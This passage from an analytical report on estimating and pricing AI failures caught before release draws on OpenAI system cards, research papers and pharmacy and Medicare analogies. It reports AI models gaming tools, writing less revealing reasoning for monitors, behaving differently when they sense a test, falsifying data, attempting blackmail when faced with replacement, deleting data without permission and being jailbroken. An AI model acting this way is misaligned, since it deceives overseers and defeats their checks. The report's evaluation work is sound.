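Based on the same record, a reasonable range to report is a factor of four in either direction, which would have covered 19 of the 20 forecasts for GPT-5.4. A forecast of 10 per 100,000 should therefore go into the value formula as roughly 2.5 to 40 per 100,000, with a warning that one of the 20 forecasts missed by far more.

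Even an accurate estimate of a failure rate goes out of date. In the typical category, the rate varied more during one model's time in service than between that model and the next, although changes to the models' standing instructions may account for some of this. OpenAI cautions in its system card for GPT-5.5 that such estimates reflect one point in time, because both the traffic and the way OpenAI processes it change. The measurements for GPT-5.4 cover two weeks, so an estimate that extends them to a year of use needs a wider range.

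### "We would have caught it"

Calculator hacking first appeared in GPT-5.1. Williams and colleagues later simulated that release and concluded that their automated audit would have exposed the behaviour before users encountered it. This is a retrospective counterfactual, a claim that a test would have found a now-known failure if someone had run it at the time.

The evidence for this claim is better than for most such claims, because the replay needs only GPT-5.1 and conversations from before its release, and a program does the searching. But the people who built the program knew what had gone wrong, and hindsight can affect which behaviours they tell it to look for, how many replies they have it read, and what they count as a hit. The claim also rests on one fairly common failure, which the researchers call limited evidence of how sensitive the audit is.

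Exposing the behaviour would have prevented it only if it had led to a working fix, and later releases give some reason to doubt that. OpenAI was already tracking calculator hacking by the time of GPT-5.4, yet it occurred three times as often in that model as in GPT-5.2.

A developer could test such a claim more strictly by having an outsider choose several past releases, some with a new failure and some without, and run the same version of the audit on all of them. The outsider should count the false alarms too, as in the tests with planted faults.

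An audit of about 700,000 real conversations found no new kind of misalignment in GPT-5.4. The researchers calculate that they could expect to notice any kind that occurs in at least 0.003% of replies. At that rate, it would appear about 20 times in the sample. The calculation assumes that the audit never overlooks a kind of failure that appears ten times or more. Even if that holds, a failure just below the 0.003% threshold would occur almost 3,000 times in 100 million replies.

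### Failures too rare to appear in a sample

OpenAI does not expect its simulation to measure anything rarer than one in 200,000 messages. A catastrophic failure that happens once in ten million conversations would probably not appear in a replay of one million.

If a failure never appears in n independent trials, evaluators can say with 95% confidence that its true rate is below about 3/n. OpenAI simulated 54,218 internal coding tasks with GPT-6 Astra and saw no misbehaviour of the highest severity. The true rate on similar tasks could still be as high as about one in 18,000, even if the monitor used to detect misbehaviour missed nothing.

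Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, try to go further by extrapolating. A model asked the same question many times does not always give the same answer, so a prompt that appears safe may produce a harmful reply once in 10,000 attempts. The researchers measure this chance for each prompt in a small test, take the ten riskiest prompts, and fit a curve to show how the risk of the worst prompt grows as the number of prompts increases:

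−log Q(n) ≈ c × n^(−k)

Q(n) is the level of risk that only one prompt in n reaches, and c and k are constants fitted to the test. In an invented example with k at about 0.3, each tenfold increase in prompts halves the left-hand side. If the riskiest prompt in 100 gets a harmful reply once in 100 million attempts, the rate rises to once in 10,000 attempts for the riskiest prompt in 1,000, once in 100 for the riskiest in 10,000, and once in 10 for the riskiest in 100,000. Without the curve, evaluators would see almost no sign of this increase in a small test.

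Jones and colleagues tested the method on Claude models, using machine-written questions about making dangerous chemicals and biological substances. When they forecast misuse for 100 times as many prompts as they had tested, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value. For the single riskiest prompt, 72% of forecasts were that close across a wider range of sizes. The average error for those riskiest-prompt forecasts was about fiftyfold on a logarithmic scale, so some of the other 28% missed by enormous factors. The longest extrapolation was to about 1,000 times the size of the test, but a popular model answers billions of prompts.

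Another approach is to make the rare failure more common, then correct for the change. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) alters a model's internal activity so that it gives harmful replies more readily, then weights each harmful reply by how much less likely the original model was to produce it. If the altered model gives a harmful reply half the time, and each such reply was 5,000 times less likely from the original, the original's rate is 0.5 ÷ 5,000, or one in 10,000. The method needed 10 to 20 times fewer replies to match the results of ordinary sampling.

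Harmless rewordings of a prompt have also been found to change the rate by several powers of ten. A precise rate for one wording is therefore a poor guide to how often the failure would occur after release, when people phrase the same request in thousands of ways. A team should estimate the rate for many wordings and average the results, weighting each by how often it expects users to choose that wording.

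### Deliberate misuse

All these methods assume that future prompts will resemble past ones. Attackers break that assumption because they rewrite a request after a refusal and tell each other what worked. A replay keeps the user's messages fixed and stops after one reply, so it cannot show what a determined person would have achieved by trying repeatedly.

For attacks, a team can estimate how many people would try and how likely each is to succeed within a given number of attempts. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems against attack, estimated the likelihood of success for GPT-6 Astra, using attacks that hide instructions in material the model reads. OpenAI reports an 8.5% chance of at least one success in 15 attempts, compared with 27.0% for the model's predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. If 200 attackers each made 15 attempts, an average of 17 would succeed against GPT-6 Astra, compared with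 54 against GPT-5.6 Sol.

Those percentages come from a selected set of 1,810 attacks, so they have the same weakness as results from any hard test set. The number of attackers is mostly guesswork, and one published method could turn 17 successes into thousands. The team should calculate the result for several possible numbers of attackers and state which assumption affects it most.

### Simulated tools

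A model that works as an agent may run programs, edit files and send messages, and its next step depends on the results. Letting an unreleased model repeat old tasks on live systems could cause the damage the developer is trying to forecast. Williams and colleagues therefore have a second model simulate the tools' responses.

The researchers tested how realistic the simulation was by showing a third model, the judge, two versions of the same task, one real and one simulated, and asking which was real. If the judge could not tell them apart, it would pick the simulated version 50% of the time. It did so 11.6% of the time when the tool simulator had little information to work from. That rose to 49.5% after the researchers gave the simulator the original conversation, a copy of the code as it stood at the time of that conversation, a database of past tool responses and read-only access to network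 services.

The replay of 54,218 tasks before Astra's release was less convincing, at 42.6%. It produced 34 flags for serious misbehaviour, such as deleting data without permission, compared with 73 for Sol. OpenAI treats this as a signal about internal use and warns against reading it as a direct measure of safety for outside customers, whose tasks differ.

The monitor judges misbehaviour from what the model writes while it reasons, so the number of flags also depends on how much that text reveals. In the same system card, OpenAI reports that Astra is less likely than Sol to include incriminating information in its reasoning. Some of the drop in flags could therefore come from less revealing reasoning rather than better behaviour.

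### Models that recognise a test

If a model behaves differently when it detects a test, even a perfect sample of prompts will give the wrong rate. Replayed chats reduce this problem. GPT-5.2 classified 5.4% of real conversations as tests, compared with 5.1% of simulated ones and at least 98.9% of the conventional tests that Williams and colleagues tried. The coding replay did worse. Astra's written reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of the simulated tasks, compared with 0.76% in the original traffic, which came from several models. When OpenAI excluded the tasks where either model showed such awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol, so awareness expressed in the written reasoning does not explain the improvement, though unexpressed awareness still might.

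*The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) defines the gap as the rate of a behaviour under test-like conditions minus its rate under conditions like real use. In its example, a model schemes in 5% of test runs, and its developer claims that the rate in use is below 10%. If other evidence puts the gap at minus 20 percentage points, the rate in use is 25%, so the claim is false even though the test seemed to support it.

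Running the same test more times cannot reveal the gap between a model's behavior in tests and in use. Vishwarupe and colleagues prove this with two imaginary models that both misbehave 50% of the time over an equal mix of test-like and realistic conditions. One misbehaves in every test and never in use, and the other misbehaves half the time in both. Only separate results for the two conditions can distinguish them. The paper applies a framework to published cases, so it doesn't estimate how large the gap typically is.

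The estimate of r may be too low if a model hides misconduct from an examiner, or too high if it acts recklessly because it thinks the setting isn't real. Britain's AI Security Institute saw Astra attack simulated outside software projects in 60 of 499 runs when its instructions did not mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. Astra often considered that the setting might be simulated, but the institute does not yet know how much this influenced the attacks.

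Apollo Research found that Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs of one test, or 0.17%, compared with 36 of 100 for Sol. The sample was large enough to estimate Astra's rate precisely, but at the model's highest reasoning setting, about half of Apollo's samples contained remarks about being evaluated. For this reason, and because it had only three days for testing, Apollo does not regard the low rates as substantial evidence about Astra's alignment.

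### When no rate can be estimated

Some findings cannot support any estimate of r. The testers may lack access to realistic traffic, or the situation may exist only in the test. Vishwarupe and colleagues recommend replacing the original claim with a restricted one that covers only what the evidence supports, and printing the two side by side.

The evidence a team needs depends on the kind of claim it makes. One well-documented case is enough to show that the model can do something. A claim such as "The model does this in 2% of conversations" needs evidence from realistic conditions, and without it the team should withdraw the percentage as an estimate of how often the behaviour occurs in real use. A claim that the rate is below some limit needs evidence that the test did not suppress the behaviour, and the team must set the limit before it sees the results.

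The entry for Claude Opus 4's blackmail finding could read: "The model attempted blackmail in 84% of runs of a fictional scenario built to leave it two options. We did not estimate the rate in use because the scenario has no established counterpart in ordinary work." The entry should also give the model version, the settings, the number of runs, the grading method and any excluded cases. It should list the evidence that would allow an estimate, such as a count of real tasks in which the model can read company email and learns that someone plans to replace it.

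## Putting a money value on a catch

After a team estimates how often a caught failure would have occurred, it must estimate the cost of each occurrence and discount the total. Hospital pharmacists have been doing this for at least 25 years. A pharmacist who reviews a patient's prescriptions logs each error, such as a wrong dose or a missing medicine, and tells the doctor. Someone then rates the chance that the error would have harmed the patient and multiplies that chance by the average cost of such harm. Pharmacists call the result cost avoidance. It doesn't appear in the hospital's accounts because it is an estimate of spending that didn't happen.

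### The pharmacists' scale

Many of these studies use a scale from Nesbit and colleagues' *Implementation and pharmacoeconomic analysis of a clinical staff pharmacist practice model* (2001). The rater assigns each error one of five probabilities of harm: 0 for no risk, 0.01 for very low risk, 0.1 for low, 0.4 for medium and 0.6 for high. A rater who chooses the highest value therefore still assumes that four in ten such errors would have done no harm.

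Ronan, Shannon and colleagues (2020), in *The Role of the Clinical Pharmacist in an Irish University Teaching Hospital*, applied the scale in a 192-bed hospital in Cork. Over three months, a pharmacist reviewed the medicines of 128 patients and recommended 113 changes. Three clinical pharmacists, an academic pharmacist and a family doctor rated each recommendation. The researchers multiplied the median rating by €1,084, their estimate of the cost of one adverse drug event (harm caused by a medicine).

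Suppose a patient's hospital chart omits a medicine she takes at home, the most common kind of problem in Cork. If the five raters choose 0.1, 0.1, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.6, the median is 0.4 and the entry is worth 0.4 × €1,084, or about €434. If one of the two who chose 0.4 had chosen 0.1 instead, the median would fall to 0.1 and the value to about €108. Because the steps on the scale are so large, one rater's choice can change the value by a factor of four.

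Raters do differ that much. Kappa, the usual measure of agreement, is 0 when raters agree no more often than by chance and 1 when they always agree. In Cork it ranged from 0.003 to 0.623. In *Development of the Liverpool Adverse Drug Reaction Avoidability Assessment Tool*, six reviewers judged whether 50 drug reactions had been avoidable. Their overall kappa was 0.31, and pairs ranged from 0.12 to 0.75. These reviewers had an easier task in one respect, because the reactions had actually happened.

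Using a single rater hides the disagreement without reducing it. In *Cost-outcome description of clinical pharmacist interventions in a university teaching hospital*, another Irish study, the lead author alone rated 4,257 interventions. An AI team that rates its own catches should have several people rate each one separately, and should publish the spread of ratings along with the median.

### Why the totals run high

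The Cork total was €42,330. The reviews took about 46 hours, which cost €2,559 at a senior pharmacist's rate or €1,764 at a junior pharmacist's. The study therefore reports benefits of 16.5 or 24 times the cost, compared with 3.1 times in Nesbit's original study.

A simple check is to convert the money back into events. At €1,084 each, €42,330 represents 39 adverse drug events prevented among 128 patients. About 1,000 other patients stayed on the same wards in those three months without a review. If they were at similar risk, roughly 300 adverse drug events should have occurred among them, and the hospital could look for those in its records. Ronan and colleagues had no comparison group, so they could not show whether the events would have occurred. An AI team can do the same check using its older products, which were released with less testing. If the team's catches imply that an untested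 product would have leaked customer data 300 times a year, the older products should have leaked data at roughly that rate.

The Cork calculation also does not discount advice that nobody followed. Doctors accepted 112 of the 113 recommendations but had carried out only 100 of them within 72 hours. *A cost–benefit analysis of hospital-wide medication reviews*, which uses the same scale, at least leaves out recommendations that doctors did not accept.

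The price of one event varies even more than the ratings. Many studies assume that an adverse drug event adds two days in hospital. *Clinical pharmacists' interventions for preventing adverse events in critically ill neonates*, from Qatar, calls this assumption conservative. *Financial impact of medication reviews by clinical pharmacists* values detecting a harmful drug interaction at €725, but cites other studies with values from €285 to €14,943. A hospital's estimated savings could therefore differ by a factor of about 50 depending on which study it cites.

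*Economic impact and clinical benefits of clinical pharmacy interventions* (Alsetohy, El-fass and colleagues, 2025) adds most of the missing discounts. It covers 19,240 interventions in four Egyptian hospitals between 2018 and 2023. Its formula multiplies the chance and cost of harm by three more numbers, which account for whether other staff would have dealt with the problem anyway, whether the doctor followed the advice, and whether the problem then went away. The first corresponds to u, the discount for other checks, and the other two together correspond to f, the discount for an imperfect fix.

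The formula is sound, but its result depends heavily on the numbers people put into it. Alsetohy and colleagues set the first number to 1, meaning no discount, whenever they judged that only a full review by a clinical pharmacist would have revealed the problem. They lowered it only when they thought it plausible that someone else would have stepped in. Starting from full credit favours the pharmacists, because nobody has to produce evidence for it.

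The total was $8.60 million, or $6.36 million under the usual two-day assumption. The higher figure uses estimates from a panel of senior doctors and pharmacists, who judged separately how long each grade of harm would keep a patient in hospital. The panel's estimates increased the savings for critically ill patients by about half and cut those for other patients by about half. Critically ill patients account for 95% of the total, so the result depends on a few judgements about intensive care, such as five extra days for the gravest errors. The lead author had also designed the software that the hospitals used to record and value the interventions.

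### Medicare's fraud detector

The Small Business Jobs Act of 2010, an American law, provided for a more independent check on a different kind of prevented loss. Medicare, the federal health insurance programme for people aged 65 and over and some younger people with disabilities, had long paid claims first and pursued fraud afterwards. The Act required the government to use predictive software to identify improper claims and stop them before payment. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, launched its Fraud Prevention System in June 2011. The software looks for unusual billing patterns and sends leads to contractors, who investigate and can take action against a doctor, clinic or supplier.

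The same law required the health department's inspector general, whose office audits the department, to certify the savings for each of the first three years. Certification required the auditors to find the figures reasonably estimated, but not to trace every dollar.

CMS's *Report to Congress Fraud Prevention System First Implementation Year* (2012) estimated that the system had stopped, prevented or identified $115.4 million in payments and saved $3 for every $1 spent. CMS called its estimates conservative, but auditors at HHS OIG did not certify them. In *The Department of Health and Human Services Has Implemented Predictive Analytics Technologies*, the auditors reported inconsistent data, missing amounts and some invalid assumptions, and said they could not determine how much these had distorted the total.

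CMS then promised to track how much money contractors recovered because of the system's leads and to better estimate what prosecutions would bring in. It also promised to begin correcting systematically for claims that turned out to be legitimate and for decisions that providers had overturned on appeal, and to include some costs it had left out of the calculated return.

For the second year, CMS introduced adjustment factors. Each factor is the share of the identified money that Medicare can expect to recover or avoid paying, based on past cases. The agency now had two totals, identified savings (all the money the investigations had flagged) and adjusted savings (the amount left after applying the factors).

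| Year | Identified savings | Adjusted savings | Costs | Return on identified savings | Return on adjusted savings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2011 to June 2012 | $115.4 million, not certified | None calculated | $34.7 million | About $3 per dollar, not certified | None calculated |
| October 2012 to September 2013 | $210.7 million | $54.2 million | $40.5 million | $5.2 per dollar | $1.34 per dollar |
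| January to December 2014 | $454.0 million | $133.2 million | $46.9 million | $9.7 per dollar | $2.84 per dollar |

The system still paid for itself after the adjustment, but by a much smaller margin. HHS OIG's *The Fraud Prevention System Increased Recovery and Prevention of Improper Medicare Payments* (2015) breaks down the third year by the action contractors took.

| Action | Identified savings | Adjustment factor | Adjusted savings |
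|---|---|---|---|
| Holding a provider's payments in escrow | $9.8 million | 96% | $9.5 million |
| Software that denies or rejects claims automatically | $7.5 million | 67% to 78% | $5.1 million |
| Software that holds claims for review | $24.0 million | 59% | $14.2 million |
| Ending a provider's right to bill Medicare | $135.6 million | 55% | $75.2 million |
| Demanding money back | $134.8 million | 15% | $20.8 million |
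| Referring a case for possible prosecution | $142.3 million | 6% | $8.4 million |

The adjustment factors are much lower for money Medicare had already paid than for money it still held. Demands for repayment and referrals for prosecution therefore made up 61% of the identified savings but only 22% of the adjusted savings. More than half of the adjusted total comes from providers who lost the right to bill, so it still depends on a forecast of the improper claims they would have submitted.

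HHS OIG's *The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services Could Improve Its Processes* (2019) traced what happened to some of the identified savings. In one case, a contractor demanded $1.8 million from a provider that had stopped receiving Medicare payments, and recovered nothing. In another, a contractor referred a provider for prosecution and reported about $630,000 as savings. It reached that figure by assuming, from an earlier limited review, that 65% of the $970,000 Medicare had paid the provider for one type of service was improper. The law enforcement agency declined the case, and when the contractor calculated the overpayment properly, it came to about $4,000. CMS had counted both the $1.8 million and the $630,000 in full in its identified savings for 2014.

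### Who gets the credit

Adjustment factors account for how much of the money was really saved. The auditors also had to decide whether the savings came from the software, since contractors also get leads from complaints and their own data analysis. In June 2014, CMS told contractors to credit the software with any action that followed an investigation it had started. Contractors could also credit it when its lead had "corroborated, augmented, and/or expedited" an existing investigation, provided they explained how.

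The auditors applied a stricter rule, counting an action only if the lead had supplied new information that helped bring it about. One contractor had opened an investigation from its own data and was already taking action when an analyst noticed that the system had flagged the same provider and added the lead to the file. The contractor reported all $981,000 as the system's savings, and the auditors refused to certify it. Contractors had reported $586 million for 2014, about $132 million more than the auditors accepted. The year before, the auditors had rejected $39.4 million, according to HHS OIG's *The Fraud Prevention System Identified Millions in Medicare Savings*. CMS objected that it had supplied documents for that money, but in the $3 million example it chose, the contractor told the auditors that the lead had made no difference.

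Even the stricter rule was generous, because it allowed only full credit or none. In one investigation, the system added two suspicious providers to those that other sources had already identified. The auditors could not divide the $16 million in identified savings between the sources, so they credited all of it to the system.

The auditors attributed $85.8 million of the $133.2 million in adjusted savings for 2014 to actions the system initiated. The other $47.4 million came from investigations to which it had only contributed. Counting only the $85.8 million lowers the return from $2.84 to $1.83 per dollar. The $85.8 million still includes some investigations that were already open, where the system's lead directly produced the action. Nobody estimated how many of the remaining providers a complaint or another analyst would have exposed a few months later, so the savings that would not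 have happened without the system could be lower still.

### A dispute over which figure to use

CMS accepted the adjusted figures for the audit, but wrote in 2014 and again in 2015 that it would go on deciding whether to expand the system "based primarily on the identified savings". It argued that the system's purpose was to find suspicious providers, and that recovering money depended on many other processes. It also pointed to benefits that neither total included, such as deterring fraud and closer cooperation with police and prosecutors.

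The inspector general objected that identified savings are not a true return on investment, because only part of them becomes money that Medicare recovers or avoids paying. Decisions about expansion should therefore be based mainly on adjusted savings.

CMS had a reasonable point that the software has worked if it correctly identifies a fraudulent clinic, even if the owner vanishes with the money. Identified savings could roughly measure how much fraud the system finds if contractors valued their cases consistently, but the $630,000 case shows that they did not. A return per dollar is a claim about money, so it has to exclude money that Medicare never got back.

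The agency used the larger figure in public. Fierce Healthcare's *When measuring fraud prevention systems, honest analysis is critical to improvement* quotes Andy Slavitt, then acting head of CMS, on the 2014 results: "Very few investments have a 10:1 return on taxpayer money." The certified return for that year was $2.84 per $1. After the three years of required certification ended, CMS's *Fraud Prevention System Return on Investment Fourth Implementation Year 2015* reported a return of $11.5 to $1 on identified savings but gave no adjusted figure.

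CMS eventually switched to adjusted savings in its report to Congress for the 2017 fiscal year, published in March 2019. But the report merged most of the system's savings with those from other anti-fraud work, so the public could no longer work out what the system itself had returned.

### Headline and adjusted value for an AI catch

Identified savings correspond to the headline value of a catch. The Medicare case shows why a team should always print the adjusted value next to the headline value. The adjustment factors serve roughly the same purpose as f, and the attribution rule is a crude form of u that can only be 0 or 1.

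In an invented example, a travel company's booking assistant sometimes reserves a non-refundable ticket for the wrong date. Testers find the fault before release and estimate that it would occur in 2 of every 100,000 uses (r). The company expects 5 million uses a day. Each wrong date would look like the customer's own mistake, so complaints would take about ten days, or 50 million uses (N), to reveal the pattern. Rebooking costs $500 (h).

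Headline value = r × N × h = 0.00002 × 50,000,000 × $500 = $500,000

That is 1,000 wrong tickets at $500 each. The team estimates a 40% chance that no other check would have caught the fault before it did harm, so u is 0.4. A retest shows that the fix removed 80% of the failures, so f is 0.8.

Adjusted value = u × f × $500,000 = 0.4 × 0.8 × $500,000 = $160,000

The discounts remove 68% of the headline value, close to the 71% that the Medicare factors removed in 2014. The similarity is a coincidence, and nobody should use either percentage as a standard discount. A developer can build its own factors the way CMS did, by averaging the results of past retests for each kind of fix. If rewriting a model's instructions has removed half of the failures on average and retraining has removed 85%, the team can use those figures as f until it has retested the fix.

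A single figure of $160,000 looks more certain than it is. The table shows how it changes when the team varies one input at a time. The range for r extends a factor of four in either direction, based on OpenAI's forecasting record. The other ranges are assumptions for this example.

| Input | Central estimate | Range | Adjusted value |
|---|---|---|---|
| r, failures per 100,000 uses | 2 | 0.5 to 8 | $40,000 to $640,000 |
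| N, uses before discovery | 50 million | 25 to 100 million | $80,000 to $320,000 |
| h, cost per failure | $500 | $250 to $1,000 | $80,000 to $320,000 |
| u, chance that nothing else would have caught it | 0.4 | 0.2 to 0.8 | $80,000 to $320,000 |
| f, share of harm removed | 0.8 | 0.64 to 1 | $128,000 to $200,000 |

If every input were at its lowest, the catch would be worth $4,000, and if every input were at its highest, $6.4 million. Five estimates are unlikely to be wrong in the same direction by that much, so this range is too wide to be useful. If the errors are independent, the team can combine them on a logarithmic scale. It takes the logarithm of each factor (4 for r, 2 for N, h and u, and 1.25 for f), squares the logarithms, adds them up, takes the square root and converts back:

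combined factor = exp √[(ln 4)² + 3 × (ln 2)² + (ln 1.25)²] ≈ 6.3

Dividing and multiplying $160,000 by 6.3 gives a range of roughly $25,000 to $1 million for the adjusted value. This range has about a 90% chance of containing the true value if each input's range does and the errors are roughly bell-shaped on the logarithmic scale. The upper end is probably too high, because a fault that occurs four times as often would also be found sooner, which lowers N.

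With the ranges assumed here, better evidence about r would narrow the estimate most. If the team knew r exactly, the combined factor would fall from 6.3 to 3.4, and the range would narrow to about $47,000 to $540,000. Knowing u exactly would lower the factor only to 5.5. A team that has measured r well but has no idea which other checks would have worked would gain more from studying u.

A range this wide can still settle some questions, including whether to buy more testing. If the test and the delay cost $10,000, they were worth it even at the low end of the range. If they cost $300,000, the company can't tell from this catch alone whether they were worth it, though the headline value of $500,000 would have suggested a clear profit.

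### Harms that resist pricing

The travel company can price a wrong ticket because airlines publish their fares. Other harms have no such price, or have one that would mislead a board.

Governments put a money value on preventing deaths, which they commonly derive from what people will pay, or accept in wages, for small changes in risk. If 100,000 people would each pay $100 to remove a one-in-100,000 chance of dying, they would together pay $10 million to prevent one expected death. A developer can use an official figure, but adding it to the cost of refunds hides whether lives were at stake. At $10 million a death, a fault expected to kill one person has the same dollar value as one that produces 20,000 wrong tickets. The team should give the expected number of deaths on its own line, with a range, and say who would have been at risk. If it also converts the deaths to money, it should state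 the value per death it used.

Catastrophic misuse, such as an attack that a model helps someone carry out, is hard to value because its probability is hard to estimate. Suppose a fault might lead to an attack that does $1 billion of damage. The expected loss is $1,000 if the chance of the attack is one in a million, but $1 million if the chance is one in a thousand. A team has no way to test which of these is closer to the truth, so it could justify almost any sum by choosing a probability to suit.

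Instead of setting a price, the team should describe what it found, which a board can still weigh against the release date. The team can state what the model helped the testers do, how much skill and time they needed, what an attacker would still have had to obtain elsewhere, and which other barriers stood in the way. It can describe the effect of the fix in the same terms. An entry might read: "Two specialists broke the safeguard in six hours. After the fix, the same two specialists and three others failed to break it in 200 hours. Account monitoring was the only other barrier, and we have not measured how often it works."

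Lost trust is hard to price. A company can compare cancelled subscriptions after an incident with the usual number, but it can't easily separate the effect of the incident from that of a price rise or a rival's new product. The total also depends on whose losses the team counts, because a customer who leaves for a competitor is a loss to the company but a gain to the competitor. Some of the harm doesn't appear in the company's accounts at all. When OpenAI's over-flattering GPT-4o update gave replies that encouraged users to act on impulse, any losses from following that advice fell on the users. A team can report how many people the fault would have reached, what they would have experienced, and what happened after the most similar public failure.

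These harms belong beside the money total, because leaving them out values them at zero. The travel company's entry could read: "Adjusted value: $160,000 (about $25,000 to $1 million), for rebooking costs only. Headline value: $500,000. Wrong tickets prevented: about 320. Not priced: missed weddings, funerals and medical appointments, and customers who would have stopped using the assistant." The 320 is the 1,000 expected failures multiplied by u and f. A reader who disagrees with the $500 per wrong ticket can multiply the 320 by a different amount.

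## Publishing what was found and what it changed

Legislators, foundations and customers usually can't question the team behind an estimate like the travel company's, as a board can, so they depend on what the developer publishes, mainly in its system cards. OpenAI's September 2026 card for GPT-6 Astra runs to more than 70 pages, but even a card that long can leave readers unsure whether any test changed the model.

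### What a card has to contain

To recognise a catch, readers need the result before the fix, the fix itself, the result after it, the version behind each result, the tester's identity, and the decision that followed. A developer can fit all of this into a few lines. For an invented travel assistant, the entry might read:

> On 4 March an outside firm got release candidate 3 to reveal another customer's booking in 12 of 400 attempts. We changed what the booking tool sends to the model. On 15 March the same firm tested release candidate 5. The old attacks succeeded in 0 of 400 attempts, and new ones succeeded in 2 of 400. The head of product moved the launch from 10 March to 20 March.

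Successes among the new attacks fell from 12 to 2, which gives an estimate of about 0.83 for f, the share of the harm that the fix removed. On the old attacks alone, the fix would appear to have worked perfectly. The entry also shows that the company accepted a ten-day delay. If the company had published only the final result, readers could not have known whether testing had improved the assistant or it had been that good from the start.

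Cards often compare a model with its predecessor instead, as OpenAI did when it counted the serious flags that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol drew on simulated coding tasks. This comparison helps customers choose between the two models, but it can't show what testing Astra achieved, because any difference could come from other changes OpenAI made between them.

The version matters because a product can change while people are testing it. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) describes this happening to SecureBio, an organisation that tests models' knowledge of dangerous biology. Partway through SecureBio's work, ChatGPT agent, which browses websites and runs code for its user, stopped carrying out long chains of searches and began answering after one short step of reasoning, usually lasting about 15 seconds. It then scored below o3, an older model, on the questions SecureBio was using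 at the time. A reader who saw only the scores might have concluded that the new product was less capable.

### With and without safeguards

In *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025), Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues argue that developers should publish two sets of results. Tests on a version of the model that refuses nothing show what the model can do, and tests on the version with refusal training and filters show how well those safeguards hold. All four work at FAR.AI, which also tests models for developers and so stands to benefit from more testing.

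Each set can mislead without the other. A model that refuses every dangerous request in testing may still do great harm if someone finds a new jailbreak, steals the model, or strips out the refusals by training it further. A model that answers dangerous requests may be harmless because it knows too little to be useful. Bowen and colleagues set out what each combination implies:

| | Safeguarded version refuses reliably | Safeguarded version often complies |
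|---|---|---|
| **No dangerous ability found** | Probably safe to release, even as a download | Perhaps safe to release, but the safeguards need work before a more capable model arrives |
| **Dangerous ability found** | Perhaps safe as a controlled online service, but not as a download | Unsafe to release in any form until the safeguards improve |

A shorter version of the argument, *Mind the Mitigation Gap* (2025), applies the table to four models. The researchers had no access to versions without safeguards, so they measured ability with chemistry questions mild enough not to trigger refusals. They then reworded the questions as dangerous requests and counted how often each model complied. OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o both answered 70% to 75% of the mild questions correctly, but GPT-4o complied with about half of the dangerous requests and o1 with fewer than 15%. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro also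 complied with fewer than 15%, but it had answered only 45% of the mild questions correctly. Both tests were therefore needed, since only compliance separated o1 from GPT-4o and only ability separated it from Gemini. The researchers chose their cut-offs, 60% for ability and 20% for compliance, for illustration, and all four models are now out of date.

Comparing a model with and without safeguards is different from comparing it before and after a fix, and confusing the two in a card will exaggerate what testing achieved. Suppose a model complies with 80% of dangerous requests without safeguards, 6% with the original safeguards, and 1% after engineers fix a weakness that testers found. The original safeguards account for 74 percentage points of the improvement and the testing for 5. If the card gives only the 80% and 1% figures, readers may credit the testers with all 79 points.

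Bowen and colleagues reviewed the companies' publications in early 2025 and found that few reported results both with and without safeguards. OpenAI did so for o1. Anthropic reported on a "low-refusal" version of its models without defining the term, Google reported only on versions with safeguards, and Meta summed up its tests for chemical, biological and similar dangers in one sentence.

### Why developers withhold detail

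Developers usually withhold details of a weakness because they could help an attacker. OpenAI left out the specifics of one group of attacks on ChatGPT agent, and its countermeasures, to avoid giving future attackers a "roadmap". The agent's system card also summarises a longer internal report on the biological safeguards, which contains information that attackers might find useful. Publishing what a model can do without safeguards is also dangerous because it shows thieves which model is most worth stealing.

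There are also practical obstacles. Some developers train a model to be helpful and to refuse dangerous requests at the same time, so they must build a version without safeguards separately. That version is itself hazardous, and OpenAI lists extra security controls to prevent theft of the unrestricted version of ChatGPT agent.

These are good reasons to keep a method secret, but much weaker reasons to withhold the date of a finding, the number of failures, their severity, or whether the fix passed a retest, because an attacker can do little with this information once the weakness is gone. Bowen and colleagues propose a compromise in which developers would tell the public at least whether a model crossed a danger threshold they had set in advance, and would give the full methods and results to government testing institutes.

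### The ChatGPT agent card

OpenAI published the ChatGPT agent card on 17 July 2025. The company had no definitive evidence that the product could help a novice cause severe biological harm, but chose to treat it as though it could and added safeguards. The card reports three rounds of attempts to break the safeguards.

| Testers | Version tested | Found | Fix | Retest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 people with doctorates relevant to biosafety | The product before release, with early safeguards | 179 submissions, 16 of them above OpenAI's internal risk thresholds | OpenAI patched some of the 16 and ruled the others allowed | No result |
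| UK AI Security Institute | First o3 with earlier safeguards, then prototypes | 7 universal attacks, over four rounds | OpenAI patched all 7 | Planned |
| FAR.AI, for 40 hours over two weeks | ChatGPT agent, exact version unstated | 3 partial weaknesses, which beat some layers of defence but not all | None stated | No result |

OpenAI either patched each of the experts' 16 serious submissions or decided on review that its policy allowed the content. It does not give the number in each group, so the 16 submissions can't be counted as 16 catches. The experts made 179 submissions in total. They thought 69 were safe and sent them in for other reasons, including 25 cases where the product had been too cautious. They considered the other 110 unsafe. The 16 serious submissions would be 9% of the 179 or 15% of the 110, but neither percentage is a failure rate, because the experts chose what to submit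 and the card does not give their number of attempts. One submission could also contain several conversations, and two could expose the same fault.

The British institute's 7 universal jailbreaks have a stronger claim to count as catches. Each is a single method that works on a wide range of forbidden requests, so it matters more than one bad answer. The institute began its work on an older model, but OpenAI confirmed that all 7 attacks worked on early versions of the new product and patched them before the launch. When the card came out, OpenAI had not yet given the institute the updated system for an independent retest, so f was unknown.

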